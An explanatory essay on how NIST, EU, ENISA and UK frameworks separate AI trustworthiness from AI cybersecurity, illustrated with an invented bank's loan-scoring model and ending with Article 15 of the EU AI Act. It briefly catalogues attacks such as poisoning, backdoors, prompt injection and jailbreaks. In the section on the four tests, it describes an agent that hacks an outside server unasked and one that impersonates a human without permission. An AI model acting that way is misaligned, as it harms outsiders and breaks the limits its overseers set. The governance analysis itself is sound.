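# AI trustworthiness and AI cybersecurity: how governance frameworks separate them and where each set of countermeasures belongs

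## Trustworthiness, cybersecurity and the places for countermeasures

AI trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify relying on an AI system: it gives correct results, does not endanger people, treats them fairly, and has someone accountable when it fails. AI cybersecurity is the protection of an AI system, its data and its model against attackers. Many official frameworks list security among the qualities that make a system trustworthy, but trustworthiness also covers problems that involve no attacker, such as a system treating people unfairly.

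Most AI systems contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model does well on the training data. Ordinary software feeds the model its inputs and acts on its outputs, and both the software and the model run on ordinary computers.

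A hypothetical bank trains a model on 200,000 past loans. Each record includes the borrower's income, debts and payment history, and whether the borrower repaid. The model estimates a new applicant's chance of repayment as a score between 0 and 1, and the bank's software approves anyone who scores above 0.80. Such systems are common enough that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI, its term for systems that forecast outcomes from historical data.

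### What trustworthiness includes

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in 2023. In the chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the institute names seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it without failure for a given time under given conditions. Accuracy belongs here, and so does robustness, the ability to keep working correctly under errors, faults or unusual inputs.
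- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody is responsible for the outcomes.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached a decision and what the output means for them.
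- Privacy-enhanced: the design respects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the bias may come from institutions and society, from unrepresentative samples, or from the way people read the system's output. NIST notes that all of these can occur without any intent to discriminate.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, which makes sense because a clear explanation of a wrong answer has little value. The characteristics can also conflict. When data are scarce, for example, a technique that protects privacy can reduce accuracy, which can in turn affect decisions about fairness. NIST gives no formula for resolving such conflicts, leaving the choice to depend on the values at stake in each setting. It is now revising the framework, so the 2023 wording may change.

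The main European list, four years older than NIST's, appears in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). It contains seven requirements drawn up by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the Commission. Like NIST's list, it includes transparency, accountability and fairness, though the group combined fairness with diversity and non-discrimination. The other four requirements are technical robustness and safety, human agency and oversight, societal and environmental well-being, and privacy and data governance. The group gave human oversight its own heading, while NIST spreads it across several characteristics. The group also asked for attention to the environment and future generations, a wider demand than anything among NIST's seven headings.

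Both lists include security. It shares a heading in NIST's list, and the European group placed it under technical robustness and safety. PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of data, records "resilience to attack and security" as the first of that requirement's four parts. So on either list, a system that attackers can easily subvert falls short of being trustworthy. A secure system is not necessarily trustworthy, though, and NIST counts highly secure but unfair systems among the undesirable ones. Even if nobody has ever touched the invented bank's data or model without permission, the model may still underrate reliable borrowers because few people like them appear in the 200,000 records.

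Some writers would give security a larger role than one item in seven. In *Security-First AI*, Tallam (2025) argues that security has to come first, because an attacker who can manipulate the data or the inputs can undo the developers' work on safety, transparency or accountability. (Tallam is affiliated with a security company and the University of California at Berkeley.) This is a sound reason for the bank to protect its model, since poor security can ruin a fair model, but protecting an unfair model does not make it fair.

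Cybersecurity also depends on some features of trustworthiness, such as human oversight. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, notes that human oversight serves for general monitoring and also helps to catch odd behaviour caused by a cyberattack. The study therefore describes both a narrow reading of AI cybersecurity, which covers only protection against attack, and a broad one, which includes several trustworthiness features. Where to draw the line between cybersecurity and trustworthiness is disputed. The narrow reading is more useful for the basic vocabulary because it gives "cybersecurity" a distinct meaning.

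### What cybersecurity protects

Security specialists traditionally have three goals, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that people with no right to information can't see it, integrity means that they can't alter it, and availability means that people entitled to the information can use it. For the bank's loan records, a leak violates confidentiality, a forged repayment history violates integrity, and criminals knocking a server offline violates availability.

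Bezombes and colleagues apply the same goals to AI and give examples of attacks on each. They place the theft of models and data under confidentiality. In these attacks, an attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and works out from the outputs how the model behaves or what it learned from. Attacks on integrity include poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the data or the model, and evasion, where the attacker makes small changes to an input that produce a large change in the output. For availability, they describe the "sponge example", an input built to drive up the model's computing time until other users can no longer get an answer. Sponge examples pose little risk to the bank, since a simple scoring model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every applicant. They matter more for large neural networks, whose workload can vary a good deal with the input.

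Researchers have since named many more attacks. The standard catalogue is NIST's, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and the terms that come up most often are these:

- Data poisoning: the attacker alters the data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its behaviour.
- Backdoor poisoning: the attacker plants a pattern during training, and the model errs later whenever an input contains that pattern.
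- Model poisoning: the attacker changes the model's weights directly, for instance while working for a supplier.
- Evasion: the attacker crafts an input so that the model errs on it. The usual name for such an input is an adversarial example.
- Model extraction: the attacker queries a model in order to learn how it works or to build a copy.
- Membership inference: the attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
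- Data reconstruction: the attacker recovers the content of training records from the model's behaviour.
- Energy-latency attack: the attacker uses queries to exhaust computing time or power, as with sponge examples.
- Prompt injection: the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it obeys the attacker. (Language models are the models behind chatbots.)
- Jailbreak: a user writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse.

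The terminology in Vassilev and colleagues' work can confuse newcomers. They write "privacy" where most security specialists would write "confidentiality", and they use it even for the theft of a company's model, which violates no person's privacy. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, they also add misuse to the goals an attacker may have. The three traditional goals fit jailbreaks badly, because a user who gets past a developer's restriction need not steal, corrupt or block anything that belongs to someone else.

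The catalogue is about to change. Hamin (2026), in the new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which has four co-authors, keeps the arrangement by stage of attack and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST put the draft out on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes a focus on agentic systems, which take actions as well as producing text, and a separate index of attacks on them. The draft speaks of "SI systems" where the 2025 edition had "AI systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", and the change of name signals no new class of machine. As OCC (2026) explains in a framework for bank examiners, the term refers to the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises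 national banks in the United States.)

### Attacks on any software and attacks on learning

An AI system is software, and attackers can break into it like any other software. Vassilev and colleagues say that many AI systems are vulnerable both to traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platforms they run on, and to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Their catalogue covers only the second kind of attack and omits flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary.

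Suppose a rival wants the bank's scoring model. The rival could guess an administrator's password and copy the file, an attack that would work the same way on any other file. Or the rival could pose as a loan broker, submit 50,000 made-up applications, and train a second model to reproduce the scores. The system is meant to answer requests like these. The bank loses the same secret either way, but a stronger password would help only against the first attack.

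In their ENISA report, Bezombes and colleagues warn against overstating the difference, noting that attacks not specific to AI could do even more severe damage to the three security goals. They regard data poisoning as a form of data manipulation, for which software engineers already have good practices, and think existing standards can address it at least in part. That seems right when a forger breaks into a bank's database, but it is less convincing when no break-in is needed. Suppose a broker arranges a few hundred small loans that borrowers repay punctually, in order to make a certain odd profile look safe. The records are accurate and every access was legitimate, but harm comes from what a model will learn from them.

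Modern cryptographic methods often have formal proofs that they are secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and most defences against attacks on them are used because they appear to work in practice. A new attack may defeat these defences, which is a good reason to place further defences outside the model.

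### Four places for a countermeasure

A countermeasure can sit in one of four places, and the place usually determines who is able to apply it.

A countermeasure in the model changes the training data, the training process or the weights. Only someone who trains or retrains the model can do this. A bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor often cannot, and has to ask the vendor to do it or rely on measures outside the model.

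Some countermeasures belong around the model, in the application that contains it. These include input and output filters, decision thresholds, limits on the tools the model may use, and human review. The bank, for example, can raise its cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 in an afternoon without changing the model's weights.

Infrastructure measures protect or improve the computers, networks, storage, identities and suppliers on which the system runs. Most conventional cybersecurity belongs here, including access control, patching and network protection. NIST assumes that much of it is already in place when it writes guidance for AI. For example, in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) selects AI-specific controls on the assumption that the organisation already has a standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems.

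Governance measures are organisational or legal. They assign duties, or require risk assessment, testing, documentation, audit or incident reporting. Banks have long used such measures. In April 2026 the US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, with the guidance announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers testing during development, validation, monitoring, clear roles and products from outside vendors. It is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, but it clearly covers loan-scoring models. For generative and agentic systems, the OCC's examiner framework lists cybersecurity as one of sixteen components, alongside human control, data governance, privacy, compliance and internal audit. A bank examiner can therefore consider both trustworthiness and cybersecurity in one review.

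When a countermeasure seems to fit in two places, it can be classified by what it changes. Deleting suspicious loan records from the training set changes what the model learns, so it counts as a measure in the model. Locking the database so that people can't add such records serves the same purpose, but it counts as an infrastructure measure.

### The loan-scoring model

The bank faces two problems. First, few of its past borrowers were recent immigrants, who have short credit records, and the model gives low scores to many who would repay. This is a trustworthiness problem and involves no attacker. Second, a dishonest broker is submitting applications with small variations to learn which harmless-looking details raise a client's score above 0.80. This is evasion, which is a cybersecurity problem. The grid lists one countermeasure for each problem in each place.

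| | In the model | Around the model | Infrastructure | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Retrain on data that include more borrowers with short credit records | A loan officer reviews every score between 0.70 and 0.85 | Storage keeps the origin of each training record and the model version behind each decision | Staff who did not build the model compare its error rates across groups before launch and every quarter |
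| Cybersecurity | Add manipulated applications to the training data, with the correct outcome attached | The application limits each broker's queries and returns a decision without the exact score | Access controls let only named staff change loan records or model files | A named officer receives reports of suspected attacks and can suspend a broker's access |

Several measures in the upper row also serve the purpose of the lower one. The loan officer is there to keep good applicants from being rejected when the model underrates them, but she may also notice that one broker's clients all score 0.81. The record of where data came from lets the bank find out why immigrants are scarce in the training set, and trace and remove false entries after a poisoning attack. Bezombes and colleagues single out oversight and data traceability as serving both purposes. They add that logs of a system's activity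 probably contain sensitive data and need protection themselves, so the bank also has to protect its new records.

Error rates can reveal attacks as well as bias, but only large attacks. Bezombes and colleagues suggest that a user who knows a system's normal error rates can treat a value outside the usual range as a possible sign of a security incident, though they concede that this works better against massive attacks than against specific ones. For example, if the bank approves 10,000 loans in a quarter and the broker slips ten bad ones past the model, the default rate rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That change is too small to notice in a quarterly report, and defaults take months to appear.

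The countermeasures in other cells help with one row and have little effect on the other. Access controls on the loan records keep out forgers and occasionally prevent a clerk's mistake, but they don't correct the shortage of immigrant borrowers. Retraining on a better sample may correct the shortage, but it doesn't stop the broker from probing. The bank also has to check whether a fix in one row has caused harm in the other. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring a system's different qualities together whenever someone proposes a new defence, because improving one can worsen another. After hardening its model against manipulated applications, the bank should compare the error rates for immigrants again.

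The two rows conflict directly in one cell. Hiding the exact score hinders the broker and any rival who wants to copy the model, but it also withholds information from an honest applicant who wants to know how close she came and what she could change. The bank can ease the conflict by giving each refused applicant the main reasons in writing and returning only yes or no through brokers' automated connections. Some of the conflict remains because a patient broker can collect these written reasons.

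## Four tests for telling trustworthiness from cybersecurity

The bank's two problems were easy to classify because nobody attacked the model that underrated immigrants, while the dishonest broker set out to fool it. Other failures are harder to classify. If a user talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the user acted on purpose, but the chatbot keeps working and the danger falls on people who may never have used it. Researchers have proposed four tests for such cases, based on whether anyone intended the harm, which direction the harm travels, which property failed, and who decides what counts as a failure.

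### What the papers mean by safety

Most of this literature contrasts "AI safety" with "AI security", and it uses "safety" much more broadly than NIST's list does. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) counts a medical system with built-in bias as unsafe. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as helping AI systems to behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". As a rule of thumb, "safety" in these papers corresponds to trustworthiness without its security component.

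The rule fails in several places. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* for the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. They first treat trustworthiness as the umbrella term for safety, security and assurance practices such as testing, much as a governance text would. Shortly afterwards they make safety the umbrella term, covering unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial", so it now includes security. Later they say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably.

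Other writers define safety more narrowly. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), a scoring scheme from two US national laboratories, makes "safety and security" one of five dimensions of trustworthiness. It puts bias under a different dimension, so a biased model fails on trustworthiness without failing on safety. Classifications of accountability also differ, with NIST listing it apart from security and Chang and colleagues putting it under security.

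### Intent and the direction of harm

Lin and colleagues sort failures by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. In their account, a security problem involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a weakness the adversary can exploit.

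They illustrate the test with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the number again, and if noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. An eavesdropper, Eve, can defeat this check by changing the message and computing a new checksum to match. To prevent this, Alice has to compute the number with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Noise and Eve could alter the message in the same way, but the unkeyed checksum protects only against noise.

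This is a good argument for considering intent when choosing a defence, but it helps less after a failure, when the user's intent may be unknown. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that casual users give AI systems hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

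Qi and colleagues also consider intent, but they start from the direction of harm. They define safety as preventing harm that a system might inflict on its surroundings, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a model perpetuating bias. Security means protecting the system itself against harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders, who might poison its training data or extract private records from it. Because this definition of security involves malicious outsiders, the test does not depend on direction alone. An overheating server, for example, harms the AI system running on it without any attacker, so the fault is neither a safety nor a security problem until somebody suffers from the outage.

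The test helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Some critics see little point in worrying about a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice, because the advice is too naive to use. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail, the part of the system that makes it refuse, is worth protecting in its own right. They argue that breaking it is a security failure even if the resulting advice is poor, and that studying such failures early prepares developers for models whose advice would be more dangerous. Models have become far more capable since 2024, which strengthens this reply.

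### Properties and policies

Chang and colleagues at the network company Cisco look at the property that needs protection. For security, they begin with confidentiality, integrity and availability. They add accountability with AI agents in mind, because people lend agents their own permissions and must then be able to audit and control what the agents do with them. The Cisco catalogue has a technical part, with 19 possible attacker goals and 40 techniques for reaching them, and a separate part with 25 categories of harmful content.

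An engineer can often apply this test before knowing who caused the failure. If customers' records appear on a public website, confidentiality has failed, whether a thief or a careless administrator put them there. But adding accountability to the security goals moves the boundary between security and trustworthiness. Ghosh and colleagues similarly add authenticity and non-repudiation to the traditional three goals. Non-repudiation means that nobody can later deny having done something, and it requires traceable logs. By that standard, a bank that keeps no record of an agent's lending decisions has a security problem even without an attacker. NIST would discuss the same gap under accountability and transparency.

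Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, separates safety from security by who decides what counts as a failure. For safety, society decides. Singhal relies on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for standards writers, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, judged by current social values. For security, the owner of a policy decides. The policy divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state.

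Singhal draws two further distinctions between safety and security. Safety covers the whole system, including its users and any misuse a designer could reasonably foresee, while security often protects the boundary of one component. Safety work can also stop once society tolerates the remaining risk, but defending against an attacker who adapts has no such stopping point. In Singhal's example, a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open is secure, but whether people are safe from it depends on the laws, liability, training and norms that govern gun owners.

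Singhal uses the test to argue that the "safety frameworks" of leading AI developers are really security policies. The developer picks the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. When people say that a model has "gone rogue", they mean that it has exceeded a limit the developer set, and another developer's policy might permit the same behaviour. To the objection that these frameworks already assess harm after release, Singhal replies that the developer still decides how much harm is tolerable. This reply is convincing for voluntary frameworks but less so for security in general, since legislators also write security rules that a system's owner can't waive. Singhal concedes that the contrasts are tools for analysing these frameworks, not fixed borders between disciplines.

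### Five failures under the four tests

Lin and colleagues explicitly place poisoning, jailbreaks and model theft under security. Most of the other verdicts in the table come from applying a paper's definition to a new case, and some are open to dispute.

| Failure | Intent | Direction of harm | Property | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data: a clerk records 500 repaid loans as defaults | Trustworthiness: an honest mistake | Trustworthiness: the model rejects good borrowers | Trustworthiness: the model is unreliable | Trustworthiness: society limits the wrongful refusals it will tolerate |
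| Poisoned data: a rival breaks in and makes the same 500 changes | Cybersecurity: a deliberate attack | Both: the rival damages the model, which then rejects good borrowers | Cybersecurity: the data lose their integrity | Cybersecurity: the rival breaks the bank's access rules |
| Jailbreak: a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent | Cybersecurity: a deliberate bypass | Both: the user defeats a guardrail, and the answer endangers other people | Both: the guardrail loses its integrity, and the answer is harmful | Cybersecurity: the user gets past the developer's refusal rule |
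| Stolen weights: an intruder copies a developer's model | Cybersecurity: a deliberate theft | Cybersecurity: the developer loses control of the model | Cybersecurity: confidentiality fails | Cybersecurity: the intruder breaks the developer's access rules |
| Unasked break-in: an agent sent to find a report hacks another company's server | Trustworthiness: no person planned an attack | Trustworthiness: the agent harms an outsider | Both: the agent acts against human values, and the server loses confidentiality | Cybersecurity: the agent crosses limits that the owners set |

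The tests agree on the clerk's mistake and on the stolen weights, though the theft is less clear-cut because the thief may later run the model without its safeguards and harm people outside the company. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a cybersecurity practitioner worries that people who use "AI security" to mean keeping a company's models out of foreign hands are protecting the organisation that builds the technology and may neglect weaknesses in the technology itself.

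Intent affects how a bank should respond to wrong labels, even when the damage to its model is the same. If a clerk mislabels 500 loan records by accident, or a rival mislabels the same records on purpose, a model trained on them in the same way will reject the same borrowers. In both cases, the bank can repair the model by correcting the records and retraining. But the rival can come back and mislabel more records, so the bank also has to find out how he got in.

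Under Singhal's test, whether poisoning is a security breach also depends on the method. The rival's poisoning is a breach because it broke the bank's access rules. The earlier broker arranged real loans to make an odd profile look safe, which broke no access rules. His plan is plainly a security breach under Lin's definition, but under Singhal's it is one only if the bank's policy forbids such schemes.

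People who use the same test can still classify jailbreaks differently. Steinmetz and colleagues adopt the distinction between harm from a system and harm to it, citing Qi and colleagues, but place the prevention of malicious use under safety. Qi and colleagues emphasise the broken guardrail and so treat the jailbreak itself as a security failure. Both readings are reasonable, because a jailbreak harms the system's guardrail and the resulting answer may harm other people. Chang and colleagues also split the case, placing jailbreak prevention under runtime security, while the answer itself would fall under harmful content. Singhal's test gives a clear result only if nothing but the developer's refusal rule matters. Under the guide that Singhal cites, designers should also anticipate foreseeable misuse, and a request for weapons advice is easy to foresee.

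The agent's break-in produces the most disagreement. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders as examples of adversaries, and they treat misaligned objectives, meaning goals that differ from what people intended, as a safety matter. On this view, the break-in is a trustworthiness failure because there is no human adversary, even though the server's owner has suffered an intrusion. The result of the direction test depends on whether the system being classified is the agent or the server, because the harm comes from the agent and falls on the server. Ghosh and colleagues describe a milder case in which an agent starts negotiating with suppliers and impersonates a human without permission. They attribute this to misaligned goals and call the result an authorisation failure, which is a security risk.

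The tests can give different results because they cover different parts of the same event. Lin and colleagues look at how it began, Chang and colleagues at what broke, Qi and colleagues at who or what was hurt, and Singhal at whose rule it broke. The theft falls under cybersecurity on all four tests, but the results can differ for an event that starts with a misaligned agent and ends with a hacked server. The narrow reading of cybersecurity, as protection against attackers, combines intent with direction. Under that reading, the event is both a trustworthiness failure for the agent's developer to correct and a cybersecurity incident for the server's owner to contain.

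### Separate fields or one field

The first argument for keeping the fields apart is that they require different expertise. Qi and colleagues explain that accidents tend to occur at fairly stable rates, so engineers can estimate them from past data and try to reduce the average loss. An attacker looks for the worst case and exploits it repeatedly. Training methods reflect this difference. Let L(w, x) be the loss, a measure of error, for a model with weights w on input x. Ordinary training chooses w to minimise the average of L(w, x) over many inputs. Training against evasion assumes that an attacker may add a small change d to each input, so it chooses w to minimise the average of the largest L(w, x + d) that any permitted d can produce for each input.

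Suppose a flaw wrongly approves one loan application in a million. A bank that handles 10,000 applications a quarter would expect one accident every 25 years and might sensibly ignore the flaw. An attacker who discovers it can trigger it with every application. Safety specialists are usually trained to estimate the accident rate and to study the people errors affect, while security specialists have practice in imagining what an attacker would do.

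Separate fields also allow targeted rules. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety rules should emphasise testing before release, and that security rules should require cybersecurity standards and an incident response plan. Medical devices offer some evidence that a general rule is not enough. As Qi and colleagues recount, US manufacturers already had to manage risks under quality regulations, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress made considering cybersecurity a legal requirement.

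The distinction may also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues caution that US law is unsettled, but suggest that a company with no guardrails could be liable when its model causes damage. A company that followed best practice might escape liability if users deliberately bypassed its guardrails, because their actions could break the causal link.

Supporters of a joint approach can reply that separating the fields leaves some problems that neither is clearly responsible for. The US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the military research agency DARPA funded defences against attack. A flaw that both accidents and attackers can trigger fits awkwardly into either programme.

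Shared causes are the main reason for joining the fields. An emergency shutdown switch is a safety device, but Lin and colleagues note that an attacker can disable it unless somebody secures it. They also observe that propagandists can exploit a predictable bias. Ghosh and colleagues argue that in agents, a small weakness in one tool can seriously harm a user several steps later. They therefore consider the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual scale for the severity of software flaws, insufficient for judging an agent's risks.

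The other reason is gaps between teams. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume this includes defence against attackers. Policymakers who are used to separating safety from security read the phrase narrowly and write rules that cover only accidents. Both groups believe they agree, even though the rules leave out attackers.

One argument against merging the two fields is that one of them may be neglected. Qi and colleagues counted words in a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. A word count is crude evidence, since a report can describe attacks under the heading of safety, but Qi and colleagues also say such reports seldom discuss adversarial weaknesses systematically. Safety can be neglected too. A team that thinks only about determined attackers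 may reject a simple filter because attackers could get past it, even though it would prevent many accidents.

Qi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues want to define trustworthiness and cybersecurity separately but manage their risks jointly, which seems the better arrangement. An organisation can accept much of the case for each approach, because the arguments for separation mostly concern skills and legal duties, while those for joining concern causes and oversight. Ghosh and colleagues, who go furthest in merging the terms, still ran separate experiments on security attacks and harmful content when they tested an NVIDIA research assistant. A company can keep two specialist teams and have both review each serious failure, though a small company may struggle to afford two teams.

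### The renaming of the UK institute

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

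Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gives this some support, since it already put both safety and security in scope. Critics were more concerned about what the institute was leaving out. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias. He added, in remarks carried by LBC, that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes.

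A second criticism has held up less well. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compared an exclusive focus on misuse to worrying about who flies an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. But Kyle's letter warned of risks from "the models themselves", and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The institute's research areas also include alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may not).

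"Security" in the new name therefore means more than cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes misaligned systems as a danger to "our collective security", meaning the security of the public, not of the AI system. When the institute studies whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the work counts as security under the intent test and as safety under the direction test. Singhal cites the renaming as an explicit shift from safety to security, which is doubtful by Singhal's own definition because a public body that assesses danger to the whole country is not simply enforcing a developer's policy.

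The AI Security Institute's field stayed mostly the same when its name changed, except that the government separated out the work on bias. Kyle had assigned that work to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which used to house the institute. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, so the separation is also one between departments.

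## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties have yet to take effect. It bans a few uses of AI and places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, border control and judging creditworthiness. The invented bank's loan-scoring model would be high-risk if the bank lent to people in the EU. Because the bank built the model itself, it would also be the system's provider, which must meet most of the requirements.

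The Act requires cybersecurity alongside accuracy, robustness, good data and human oversight. Providers and standards writers therefore have to decide which measures count towards which requirement. The draft cybersecurity standard defines its scope narrowly.

### ENISA's two readings and three layers

ENISA's advice dates from 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Bezombes and colleagues published their narrow and broad readings of AI cybersecurity in March of that year. The narrow reading covers only attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, while the broad one adds data quality, oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability. The bank's security team would keep forgers away from the loan records under either reading, but under the broad one it would also be concerned with the quality of the records.

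European standards committees had already split between the narrow and broad readings. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies, share a committee on cybersecurity and data protection (JTC 13) and another on artificial intelligence (JTC 21). Bezombes and colleagues found that JTC 13 followed the narrow reading, mainly by adopting international information security management standards. JTC 21 had taken the broad reading, with projects on data quality, AI management and trustworthiness.

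In their ENISA study, Bezombes and colleagues warned that the AI and cybersecurity communities might each handle trustworthiness in their own way. Europe could then end up with two sets of robustness standards that might conflict. They were particularly concerned about conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law before it goes on the market. If each characteristic has its own standard and assessment method, nobody may notice when two characteristics conflict, as transparency and cybersecurity sometimes do. They recommended formal links between the standards committees.

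The committees followed this advice in part. They gave the AI Act's cybersecurity standard to a JTC 21 working group called "Joint standardization on cybersecurity for AI systems", so the AI committee handles both subjects. But the group's draft follows the narrow reading. JTC 13 is preparing standards for another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, beginning with a vocabulary in CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. Some AI products fall under both laws, so two committees are still writing security requirements for the same products.

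ENISA published a second scheme three months after the first. Polemi and Praça (2023), in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, arrange good practice in three layers:

- Cybersecurity foundations: the basic practices for any computing environment that hosts AI, including risk management, certification and compliance with security law.
- AI-specific cybersecurity: practices for the peculiarities of AI components, their life cycle and the threats to them, whatever the industry.
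- Sector-specific cybersecurity: further practices for AI in a particular field, such as health, energy or telecommunications.

The bank would patch its servers under the first heading and defend its model against the dishonest broker under the second. Rules written for banks would come under the third. Polemi and Praça's main recommendation is to treat AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing security work, since an AI system is one more asset on its network.

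They separate the layers clearly but use the word "cybersecurity" broadly. Their list of threats to the underlying infrastructure includes human error, floods and fires as well as malicious acts. For AI, they want organisations to assess "social threats" such as bias and unfairness. A cybersecurity risk assessment could therefore include the bank's underrating of immigrants, which Bezombes and colleagues' narrow reading would exclude. ENISA published both studies in the same year, so a reference to "ENISA's view" of AI cybersecurity needs to give the study's title.

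### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act's cybersecurity requirement sits in Article 15, which has five paragraphs and the heading "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity".

Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life cycle. It sets no figures, such as a maximum error rate, so a bank, for example, has to work out suitable levels from its model's purpose and risks.

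Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. It does not mention cybersecurity by name, perhaps because attackers adapt, which makes cybersecurity harder to benchmark.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect.

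Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its surroundings. Suggested means include backup plans and fail-safe plans. For example, if the credit bureau's data feed breaks and every applicant appears to have no debts, the bank's software could stop scoring and send the applications to loan officers.

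The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns next. Suppose the bank keeps retraining its model on the loans the model approved. Immigrants whom the model rejected never get a loan, so they never produce a record of repaying one. The next version then has as little evidence about them as the last, even if no one attacks the system.

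Paragraph 5 addresses attackers. It requires systems to be resilient to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For AI-specific vulnerabilities, they must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

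That list grew during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which Bezombes and colleagues quote, named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures to "prevent and control for" them. The final text adds poisoned components and attacks on confidentiality, and it also requires providers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. Without these added duties, a provider could have spent its whole budget on prevention and had no plan for handling a successful attack.

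Paragraphs 4 and 5 divide problems much as the intent test does. The clerk's 500 mislabelled loan records are a robustness and data quality problem, and the rival's are also a cybersecurity problem under paragraph 5.

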